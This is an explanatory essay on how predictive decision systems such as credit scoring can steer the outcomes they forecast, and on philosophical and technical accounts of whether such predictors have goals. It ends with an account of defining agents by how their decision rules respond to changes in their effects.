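# Agency, intent and unintended steering in predictive decision systems

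## How a forecast changes what happens to people

A predictive decision system estimates something unknown about a person, usually something in their future, and an organisation uses the estimate to decide how to treat them. For example, a bank estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan, a court estimates whether a defendant will return for trial, and a hospital estimates whether a patient will soon be readmitted. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as widespread in criminal justice, health care, education, employment and finance. Online platforms similarly forecast which post or advertisement a user will click and use the forecast to choose what to display.

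Developers mostly judge these systems by the accuracy of their forecasts. But a forecast also affects what happens to the person, which can change the outcome the system was forecasting.

### From old loans to a new interest rate

Imagine a lender that makes small personal loans and wants to know which new applicants will default. It has several years of files on past borrowers, which record each person's income, debts, time in their current job, and whether they repaid or defaulted. The lender runs these files through a *training process*, which adjusts a formula to make the *loss* as small as possible. The loss is a number that measures how far the formula's forecasts are from what the past borrowers did. It grows when the formula assigns a low risk to someone who defaulted or a high risk to someone who repaid. The trained formula is the *predictive model*, which takes in an applicant's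 details and returns an estimated chance of default.

The estimate affects applicants only through a *decision rule*, which the lender uses to turn it into treatment. Here, the lender charges a higher interest rate when the predicted risk is higher. The managers chose this rule because risky loans have to earn more to cover the losses. An applicant named Marta, whose details resemble those of past defaulters, pays a high rate, while her neighbour, who has been in the same job for longer, gets the same loan at a lower rate.

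Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three kinds of automation in the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*. An organisation can put rules that its staff wrote by hand into software, or it can train a model to copy its staff's past judgments. The lender uses the third kind, learning from repayment records how to tell good risks from bad ones. Its staff therefore no longer argue about how much weight a steady job deserves, though they may still argue about what to predict.

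The forecast affects Marta through her interest rate. A higher rate raises her monthly instalment, which leaves her with less to fall back on when the car breaks down and makes her more likely to miss payments than she would have been on her neighbour's terms. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) opens with the same example. This is called *performative prediction*, in which using a forecast changes the outcomes being forecast. The training process did not account for this effect. The old files show what borrowers did at the rates they were paying, and the loss compares forecasts with outcomes but has no term for how the rate affected those outcomes.

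When the lender retrains its model next year, the data will include Marta's default as one more case of a person with her profile who failed to pay. Applicants the lender turned away have no repayment record, so the new data come only from the loans it granted. Fybish and Susnjak classify these as two distinct feedback loops, one through the outcome and one through the selection of cases, and both can operate at once.

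Acting on a forecast does not always make it come true. A hospital that predicts a patient's readmission may send a nurse to visit, and the visit may keep the patient at home, making the forecast wrong. A higher interest rate does not cause every borrower to default, and its effect on defaults in a real loan portfolio has to be measured.

### Targeting, steering and self-fulfilling prophecy

*Deliberate targeting* is a person's or organisation's choice of particular people or a group to treat in a certain way. If the managers decided to charge everyone in one district more, they would be targeting that district. *Steering* is a systematic change in people's behaviour or circumstances caused by a system, whether or not anything aims at it. Borrowers with files like Marta's are steered towards default by the rates they pay. Nobody at the lender chose this outcome, since defaults cost the lender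 money. But the managers did choose to charge people with high scores more, even if they never picked Marta and could not have said in advance who would score high. It is harder to say whether that choice already singles her out.

When steering pushes people towards the predicted outcome, the forecast may be a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. King and Mertens define it by four elements in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*: someone treats a prediction as credible, someone acts on it or relies on it, the people or institutions it concerns are sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome comes about as a result. Marta's loan has all four. The lender trusts the score and uses it to set her rate, the rate affects her budget, and she defaults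 for that reason.

This definition drops Merton's requirement that the prediction start out false. Suppose that Marta would have repaid at the ordinary rate. The forecast turned a good loan into a bad one, and King and Mertens call the prophecy "transformative". Suppose instead that she was going to lose her job in the autumn and default then, but the high instalments made her default in the spring. The rate still caused her default, just as a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started another. King and Mertens count this as self-fulfilling too, and call it "operative". If a flood ruins a borrower a week after signing, and she would have defaulted whatever the rate, the forecast is correct but not self-fulfilling. The lender cannot easily tell these borrowers apart, because all their files end with a default.

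A forecast can also change what is recorded about people without changing what they do. If software predicts crime on a street, more officers patrol it and record offences that would have gone unseen elsewhere, so recorded crime rises even if residents behave as before. A lender could produce the same effect by declaring a default after one missed payment for customers it rates high-risk, but after three for those it rates low-risk.

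According to King and Mertens, usually nobody intends the outcome. The people who make the prediction want to find out what is likely, and the people who use it want to go about their business with that information. Both treat Marta's riskiness as a fact about her, although it partly depends on what the lender does. King and Mertens call this a process mistake. It is hard to notice because people usually check a model by comparing its forecasts with the outcomes, and a self-fulfilling forecast passes that check.

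King and Mertens illustrate the point with imagined police captains whose software, because of a bug, forecasts crime at random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places, records more crime there and grows more confident in the software. Another rotates different officers through those places without adding patrols, finds no more crime than elsewhere and starts to look for the fault. The example doesn't show how often real organisations are misled in this way. King and Mertens also grant that a controlled study, with a comparison group for whom nobody uses the forecast, could expose the effect, but they worry that organisations often have to act before such a study is feasible.

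People can make a forecast come true even when they understand how their actions affect it. A police captain who knows this could exploit the effect to make the forecasts look good. Doctors who withdraw life support after a poor prognosis know that the patient will die and that their decision will make the prognosis true, but they do not intend a poor outcome as such.

### What "the algorithm wants" could mean

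Suppose a newspaper writes that the lender's algorithm wants poor people to default. At least four things in the case might be said to have a goal, so nobody can judge the claim without knowing which one it refers to.

The finished model is the narrowest of them. Marta's details go in and a number comes out, and the model would return the same number if every earlier borrower had since gone bankrupt. Real banks seem to prefer it that way. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, a newsletter article from the European Central Bank's supervisors, report on workshops with 13 banks, none of which let its models go on learning after deployment. (The sample is small, and they warn against generalising from it.)

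The training process, by contrast, responds to how past loans turned out. It keeps changes that reduce the model's prediction error, so it would have produced a different model if past borrowers had behaved differently. If any part of the lender's software works towards accurate forecasts, it is this process. But it uses only past records, and it stops once the model is ready.

The organisation has aims in the ordinary sense, such as profit, growth and perhaps a good reputation, because the people who run it do. An outsider cannot infer those aims from the model alone, because the same model with the same loss can be consistent with different aims. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss an algorithm, studied by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, that a healthcare system used to find patients who would benefit from extra care. Its developers designed it to predict healthcare costs. Black patients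 had lower costs than equally ill patients who were not Black, so the algorithm understated how much they would benefit. The usual explanation is that costs were a poor proxy for need. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the healthcare system may have mainly wanted to cut costs, in which case the prediction target matched its aim and the fault lay in the aim itself.

Finally, forecasts, treatment and new data form a loop. After several rounds of lending and retraining, the loop may settle into a pattern that nobody planned and the loss function doesn't specify, such as a class of borrowers who always pay more and default more. Someone who says that "the system" wants this pattern is talking about the whole loop, so replying that the model is only a formula doesn't address their claim.

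The meaning of the newspaper's sentence, and probably its truth, therefore depends on what its subject refers to. If it refers to the lender, the claim is implausible, because the lender loses money on defaults. If it refers to the training process, the claim confuses few errors with many defaults. If it refers to the loop, the claim may loosely describe a real tendency. If it refers to the finished model, it is unclear what evidence would bear on the claim.

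Official definitions are also ambiguous about objectives. The glossary of EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), a survey of banks by the European Banking Authority, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. An explicit objective is presumably one that somebody wrote down, but it is unclear whether an implicit one belongs to the model, its training or the bank.

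### Predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "predictive optimisation" for practices like the lender's, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and makes decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. A college practises it when it uses machine learning to forecast each applicant's first-year grades and selects those with the best prospects. A written rule that admits everyone above a certain test score falls outside the definition because it uses no machine learning, and a model that imitates past admissions officers does so because it predicts no future event. Ranking high schools by the expected success of their pupils is also excluded, because it leads to decisions about schools, not applicants.

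Wang and colleagues set out the real advantages of predictive models before challenging them. Human judgment is noisy, expensive and often biased, while committees tend to write crude rules that are seldom tested. A model could be more consistent, and its stated target at least shows what the organisation is selecting for.

They raise seven objections to this. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. What the developers can measure, such as arrests, may differ from what matters, such as crimes. The people in the training data may differ from the people the system later judges. Many social outcomes are hard to predict accurately. Error rates can differ between groups in ways that no technical adjustment fully removes. Giving people a real chance to contest decisions reduces the savings. People also change their behaviour to get a better score.

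To see how widely the objections apply, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 potential examples. They studied eight of these closely, including the loan company Upstart and the hiring firm HireVue, choosing cases that were consequential, widespread and well documented. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. This supports the objections for the most consequential uses, but it does not show how often such systems do harm. Their 2023 draft called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate" and placed the burden of proof on developers, while the abstract of the 2024 journal version says instead that it fails "on its own terms".

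The objection about predictions and decisions is the one that applies to Marta. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy problems need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain, because the umbrella does not affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no such problem in their analysis, but found many in which the decision-maker clearly needs to know what the decision will cause. They cite research in which higher bail raised the likelihood of reoffending and the choice of repayment options changed the default rate. A premium on a loan can likewise reduce the chance of repayment, and standard training methods do not model that effect.

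Acting on a forecast can help people or do nothing for them. Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, while an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak effects or none. They argue from these mixed results that a predictive system should be evaluated like a policy, by its effects once in use.

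These systems are common. ASTP (2025), the technology-policy office of the US health department, reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023, most often to forecast the course or risks of inpatients' illnesses. Singh and colleagues describe a strong increase in European banks' uses of AI, including credit scoring, between 2023 and 2024. In a spring 2026 survey answered by 85 banks, EBA asked which AI techniques they use to assess creditworthiness. In the annex to the newsletter article, ECB Banking Supervision notes that the banks rely on well-established machine learning and that none reported using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, for credit scoring. Liu and colleagues report that over 60% of the US population lives where judges use risk assessment tools, though that figure dates from 2019.

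All such counts depend on the definition of AI. Singh and colleagues mention that it is still unclear whether logistic regression, a simple and long-established statistical method, qualifies as AI under the EU's AI Act. A survey of AI may therefore miss lenders whose systems work just like the invented one.

A case like Marta's raises three questions. Does the system have a goal, and if so, does that goal belong to the model, the training process, the organisation or the loop? Does the system steer her, and would it do so even if nobody wanted it to? If nobody chose her as a target, does that change whether someone has singled her out, whether she is less free, or who must answer, legally or otherwise, for what happened to her?

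## What it means to say that a predictor has a goal

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what a system needs in order to have a goal. Some say a system has a goal if attributing one to it helps to predict what it does. Others look at the process that shaped the system, or at the people who built it. These accounts differ on whether the lender's model has a goal, and on which part of the lender's operation the goal belongs to.

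### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from its material make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent, asks what such an agent would believe and want in its place, and expects it to act accordingly. People do this when they play chess against a computer. They expect the program to move its queen out of danger because it "wants" to keep it, which is much easier than tracing the program's code.

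Dennett argues that we attribute goals to a system in order to predict and explain its behaviour. If an attribution does this well across a wide range of behaviour, it does not also have to match some inner fact about the system. On his view, then, any system whose behaviour people can predict in this way has goals. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett as saying that whatever is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system.

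Dennett's denial that having a goal involves a further inner fact is contested. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take it to mean that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is goal-directed. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, read Dennett as recommending a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is.

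Suppose a loan officer wants to guess Marta's score before the model returns it. She could treat the model as an agent that wants to forecast accurately, and ask what such an agent would conclude about a person with Marta's debts and short time in her job. If the officer knows roughly how often such people default, she will get close. But if the model is a simple formula with a dozen weights, she can calculate the exact score in a minute and doesn't need to assume the model wants anything. If the lender replaces the formula with a neural network of several million weights, she can no longer do the calculation, and assuming the model wants accuracy becomes her best way to guess the score. On Dennett's view, the lender's model could therefore acquire a goal through a change of software, even though it does the same job. There is also little "voluminous" behaviour to predict in a system that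 returns one number per applicant.

The newspaper's claim that the algorithm wants poor people to default is wrong even on this permissive view. A high score leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, so a model with that goal would give every poor applicant the highest score it could. The lender's model gives a low score to a poor applicant with a steady job.

### Objectives that compress behaviour

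Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of hypothesis about them. A "device" hypothesis states directly which output follows which input. An "agent" hypothesis states an objective and assumes that the system usually picks whatever action serves it best, with some rate of error. The observer gives the two kinds equal probability at the start. If *D* is the probability that the device hypotheses together assigned to the recorded outputs, and *G* is the probability that the agent hypotheses assigned to them, then Bayes' rule gives

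P(agent) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

Simple hypotheses can start with more weight than complicated ones. In one version, a device description that takes *n* bits has a starting weight of 2 to the power of −*n*. An objective can compress a system's behaviour by predicting the same outputs equally well in fewer bits than a device description. If the shortest adequate device description takes 30 bits and an objective weighted in the same way takes 20, the objective has more weight by a factor of 2 to the power of 10, or about a thousand to one, provided no other hypothesis matters.

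Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with examples taken from Dennett. Newton's laws directly predict the curved path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain the curve. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "start heating below the set temperature", is about as short as the goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is very short, so a system can count as an agent even if it only reacts to the current position.

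They tested the calculation on a triangle moving through a small grid with four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. The device hypotheses were more than 100 trillion rules for choosing the next move from the last move and the kind of cell ahead. Some paths fitted a device better, and others fitted an agent better.

A simple credit formula resembles the thermostat, while a large network looks more like AlphaGo's. But an observer who knows the rules of Go can work out good moves from the goal of winning, whereas the goal "forecast defaults accurately" doesn't determine a single score until the observer adds the facts about which borrowers default. The calculation lets the observer assume that the agent's environment is already known. If the description has to include the facts about defaults, much of the saving probably disappears,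 since they are roughly what the network's weights record.

*Discovering Agents* (2022), which defines agents by their causal relation to the world, also criticises compression for working badly where a system has only a few possible behaviours and for relying only on what the system actually does. Ten years of scores might fit the objective of accuracy very well without showing what the model would do if borrowers began to behave differently.

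### Goals that come from learning

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that whether a system has goals depends on its history. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. For example, a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them good to eat, and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in the state that goes with red pellets. According to Dretske, the pecking is an action because the bird learned to peck in response to that inner state, and learned this partly because the state correlates with something in the bird's surroundings.

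Butlin objects that AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that labels photographs, would also pass. During training it develops an inner pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas and learns to output "panda" when the pattern occurs. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It performs a function, as a heart does, and hearts are not agents. Dretske's conditions must therefore be too weak. (This step relies on the intuition that AlexNet has no goals, and someone without that intuition could stop here.)

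Butlin looks for what is missing by comparing two kinds of machine learning. In *supervised learning*, which produced AlexNet, the feedback after each output gives the correct answer, and the output doesn't affect which example comes next. In *reinforcement learning*, the system receives a numerical reward after each action but isn't told what the right action was, and its action partly determines the situation it faces next.

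This difference affects what the system can learn. Butlin's example is a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. A move may earn no points and still be the only way to reach a position where many points are available. The program keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

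*R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *R* is the reward it just received, *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. If the new situation looks promising, the estimate for the move that led there goes up, even if that move earned nothing. Over many games, credit for a reward passes back to the early moves that made it possible.

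Such a system comes to produce outputs because of their later effects, which Butlin calls instrumental behaviour. He concludes that something is an agent if and only if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to promote some form of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

He connects this to goals through biology. On a standard view, a heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped their owners to reproduce. Learning, like natural selection, preserves features that have the right effects, so the weights of a trained network can have functions too. A goal requires more than a function, because it belongs to a whole system. A system has a goal when the learning process lets us explain its outputs by their contribution to reward over an episode.

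Butlin accepts some surprising consequences. A reinforcement learner keeps its goals after training stops, because its outputs still have the right history. But a system trained by supervised learning to copy its behaviour perfectly has no goals, and neither does a language model trained only to predict the next word.

On this account, the lender's model has the function of forecasting defaults but has no goal. It learned from past loan files that recorded whether the borrower defaulted, and its outputs did not affect which file came next.

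### A predictor retrained on its own results

Retraining complicates this verdict, because Marta's score contributed to her default, which goes into the data for next year's model. The outputs of the lender's system therefore affect its later inputs, so one of Butlin's reasons for denying goals to AlexNet no longer applies.

Butlin's other reason, which still applies, is that even if AlexNet's outputs had affected its later inputs, its learning method could not have exploited this, because it compares each output only with the correct answer for that input. The lender's retraining works the same way. It uses Marta's details and her default to fit a formula that gives people like her a high risk score. It has no information about what would have happened at a lower rate. If the model had given Marta a low score and she had repaid because of the lower rate, her file would have supported that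 score just as well, and the retraining does not favour either outcome over the other.

A group of borrowers who always pay more and default more may therefore persist because of its own effects without being anyone's goal. Butlin mentions a similar case from the debate about biological functions, in which a gas leak lasts because the gas poisons everyone who tries to repair it, but it would be odd to call the poisoning the leak's function.

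Small changes in how the lender learns can affect whether it has a goal. Suppose it tries different rates on similar applicants and learns which earns the most. Butlin says systems for solving these *bandit problems* are generally not agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. But if customers return, and the system learns that a cheap first loan leads to a profitable second one, it is choosing early outputs for the sake of later opportunities. It then meets Butlin's conditions for agency, with profit as its goal.

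A less clear case is a lender that runs several versions of its model for a year and keeps the one with the fewest errors. A version might make the fewest errors because it made borrowers behave more predictably. Butlin doesn't discuss this arrangement, but he considers some systems agents even though they record only the total reward following each choice and don't represent the situations in between. Selection by a year's results looks similar, although the lender's staff do the selecting.

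Butlin's account is of limited use to anyone who mainly wants to predict what a system will do. Two models with identical weights return identical scores, whichever kind of learning produced them. The account can explain why only one of them has a goal, but that doesn't help predict the next score. Butlin also says that the account still needs testing against biological cases.

### Goals that belong to the designers

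Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that AI systems can pursue goals but argues that the goals belong to people. Popa defines an agent minimally, as something distinct from its environment that acts there on its own, according to a goal or norm it need not represent. Animals meet these conditions because survival and reproduction are goals for them, even if they don't think about either. Artificial systems can meet them too, but their actions make sense only in light of the problems people built them to solve. A system may set its own sub-goals, but these still serve the purpose people designed it for.

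Popa's main example is an app that monitors users' mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. We can explain this only by looking beyond the software's workings to its designers, who wanted people to seek help and preferred false alarms to missed cases.

On this view, the goal in the lender's case belongs to the organisation rather than the model. Nobody there wanted Marta to default, so her default is no one's goal. Popa treats unintended harmful behaviour as a failure to meet the designers' goals or wider social norms, as when a robot toy meant to entertain a child runs into the child.

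However, the fact that a goal came from someone else doesn't show that it still belongs to them. A new employee may adopt the lender's aim of reducing defaults because her manager told her to, and it becomes her aim as well. Popa says that only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, pursue their own goals, but this claim needs an account of what makes a goal one's own. "The designers' goal" can also be hard to identify, because data scientists, managers and the board may want different things from the same model.

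Popa and Butlin disagree less than they may seem to. Butlin grants that people design learning procedures for a purpose, and Popa grants that machines can be agents in a minimal sense. But when a machine learns to pursue a reward that engineers chose for it, Butlin holds that the goal is the machine's, while Popa holds that it remains the engineers'.

### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness

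In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness in the spirit of Dennett. A decision is goal-directed towards an objective to the extent that one can predict the decision well by assuming that it optimises that objective. A mouse that always takes the best route to the cheese scores higher than one that wanders at random.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective. If someone removes the cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse searching for it looks the same as one that is wandering. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect, which may deal with this case. But Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting an objective depends on how the researcher sets up the problem.

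Their more general objection is about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry, and its path through the maze fits all three. Similarly, the scores from the lender's model fit the goals of forecasting default, forecasting default among people who get loans, and matching the lender's records, including any errors in them. The calculations also become unmanageable when several agents respond to one another, which matters for lending because applicants change their behaviour to get better scores.

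Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. Another classifier, trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, did no better than chance. This result is weaker than their conceptual arguments. They concede that the classifier may have been unsuited to the job, although two different types failed, and information that is hard to find in raw weights may be easier to find in what a network does with an input.

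They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. They think researchers can keep using such measures but should state their assumptions and study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations. One can accept most of this and still find the measures informative. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people can measure it once they agree on the frame.

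Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and the model attempted each one ten times. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

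Other grids contained a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys matter in games.

They then trained *probes*, which are small classifiers, to reconstruct the map from the model's *activations*, the numbers passing through its network. The best probe identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. Many errors may therefore come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Another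 probe predicted the model's next move with 66.5% accuracy after the model had reasoned about it, against 25% for guessing. Predictions of the next five moves were most accurate when they used activations from before the reasoning, but they were still right only 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing.

The evidence that the model uses this inner map is limited. The real map usually explained the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did. The reconstruction did better only when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, which presumably also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal. When they altered the activations, the model's choices changed only if they edited all layers at once. They describe the causal link between the inner map and behaviour as an open question.

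The study answers some of Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts by showing that researchers can separate a lack of ability from a lack of direction, at least roughly, in one model on a simple task. But the researchers wrote the goal into the instructions, so they didn't have to decide which of several goals the behaviour revealed. Identifying the goal is the harder problem with the lender's model, which follows no route that anyone could compare with the best one.

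### Usefulness as evidence

List takes up Dennett's idea to argue that AI systems could have free will. He defines free will as being an intentional agent with alternatives to choose from and control over the resulting actions. He thinks that Dennett makes agency depend too much on the observer, and proposes that the success of the intentional stance is only evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive and not the ability itself. Physicists likewise believe in gravity because it explains so much. The evidence for agency is strongest when behaviour can't be adequately explained without goals.

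A critic may say that an AI system is really just an algorithm. In reply, List argues that people can also be truly described in terms of cells and electrical signals, and that this doesn't make descriptions of them in terms of beliefs and goals false. Someone who wants to know why people vote as they do needs to know about their beliefs and goals.

Freire and colleagues are more sceptical, because people attribute intentions so easily. In a classic experiment, viewers of an animation saw pursuit and fear in the movements of triangles and circles. Users of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding because of superficial cues. Because people attribute goals where there are none, their readiness to attribute a goal to a system is poor evidence that it has one. Freire and colleagues ask for independent support, and find no strong evidence that current AI systems have the intentionality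 people ascribe to them.

List could reply that his criterion is explanatory success, not what people find natural. By that criterion, there is little support for saying that the lender's model has goals. The best explanation of Marta's high score mentions her debts and her short time in her job, and adding that the model wanted to be accurate explains nothing more about her case. But it is hard to explain why the lender uses the model at all without mentioning what the lender's managers want.

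### Goals that nothing in the system represents

The most serious objection to calling a predictor goal-directed is that "minimise the loss" describes how it was trained. The lender's finished model has weights for income, debts and job tenure. It need not contain anything that represents the loss, or accuracy as something to achieve. If the lender deleted the loss function, the model would still return the same scores. On this view, people who say that the model is trying to reduce its errors have mistaken the cause of its behaviour for an aim.

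*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) makes a similar distinction about deception. A stick insect's body fools predators through adaptation, without the insect deciding to fool them. An image generator trained until a second network can't tell its pictures from real ones also "tricks" that network through adaptation. A poker player who bluffs is different, because she acts in order to influence what her opponent believes. The lender's model seems closer to the stick insect.

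One reply is that training can produce inner representations as a by-product. List cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a language model might develop something like beliefs because they help it predict text. A large credit model might similarly come to represent something like a borrower's financial strain. Even so, representing how things are would not give the model a goal.

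The better reply is that a goal need not be represented at all. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They also cite research in which real mice kept track of their progress through a task, which can be done without explicitly representing the goal. Popa's animals pursue survival without being able to think of it. If these are real cases of having a goal, the lender's formula isn't shown to lack the goal of low loss just because nothing in it represents low loss.

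This reply answers an objection to saying that the model has a goal, but it isn't evidence that the model has one. In the other cases, something besides a representation supports the attribution. The mouse changes direction when the yellow thing moves, and animals have a long history of selection for survival. The Atari program makes its moves because similar moves led to reward. Low loss explains why the lender's model has the weights it has, but this supports attributing the goal to the training process, because the finished model no longer responds to how loans turn out.

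Smith and colleagues warn that questions about the goals of current language models are hard to settle and may have no determinate answer. They suggest changing the circumstances and observing whether the behaviour changes too. *Discovering Agents* bases its definition on a related idea, that an agent would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. For the lender, this means asking whether the scores would change if they no longer affected what borrowers pay.

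## Testing for goals by changing the system's effects

Suppose the lender stops using its scores to set interest rates and charges everyone the same rate. Borrowers like Marta pay smaller instalments, and fewer of them default. The finished model still gives them high scores, because neither the formula nor their details have changed. If the lender retrains the model on the new loans, their scores fall. In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues use this kind of response to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A *policy* is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does.

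They start by comparing a rock with a firm. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, and a firm may set the price that earns it the most profit, so both are optimal for some outcome. The rock's size doesn't depend on the pipe and would stay the same if the pipe were wider. But if customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably charge something else, because it chose its price for the effects that price has. An observer who looked only at what the rock does, as the compression approach does, could mistake it for an agent.

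### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1.

If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese if it moves right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is on the left. The chance of this is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese chooses right.

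Now the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1. Choosing right then succeeds only 30% of the time, and choosing left 70%, so a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change switches to the left. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way instead has the same effect. If the experimenter makes both changes, right is the best choice again.

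| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If a mouse goes right in all four cases, it may just like going right, but if it goes right, left, left and right, its choices are hard to explain without referring to the cheese.

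The mouse has to be able to learn about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese only once, after the mouse has settled into its habits, the mouse will still go right and miss the cheese, and the experimenter will learn nothing about what the mouse wants. The new odds have to hold over many trials so that the mouse can adjust.

### Finding the arrows

Kenton and colleagues turn the example into a general procedure using *causal graphs*. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the mouse's graph, an arrow runs from its choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. This graph shows what the choice affects but not why the mouse makes it.

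To show that, they give every variable a second node, its *mechanism*, which stands for the rule that determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the 0.75, and the mechanism of getting the cheese is the 0.9. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Since changing the 0.9 changes the decision rule, an arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism to the choice's mechanism. This arrow goes from outcome to choice, the opposite direction to the ordinary arrows.

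An experimenter finds the arrows by testing one pair at a time. To learn whether the cheese's mechanism affects the decision rule, she holds every other variable and mechanism fixed, changes the odds, and checks whether the rule changes. If it does, she draws an arrow from the mechanism to the rule.

She also needs to know which outcomes the mouse cares about for their own sake. It responds to how slippery the ice is, which could mean that it cares about where it stands or only about getting cheese. To check, she gives the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up. If it only wants cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Then she changes the setup so that the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes. If the decision rule still changed with the odds, the reason would have to be something other than the choice's effects.

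When a variable's mechanism responds to an outcome and passes these checks, the procedure labels the variable a decision and the outcome its goal. Nobody has to say in advance who is deciding or what their goal is. Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent picks the best available option in every situation.

### Thermostats and frozen models

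By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, even though it seems to keep a room warm on purpose. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat wouldn't adapt. It would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But if the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

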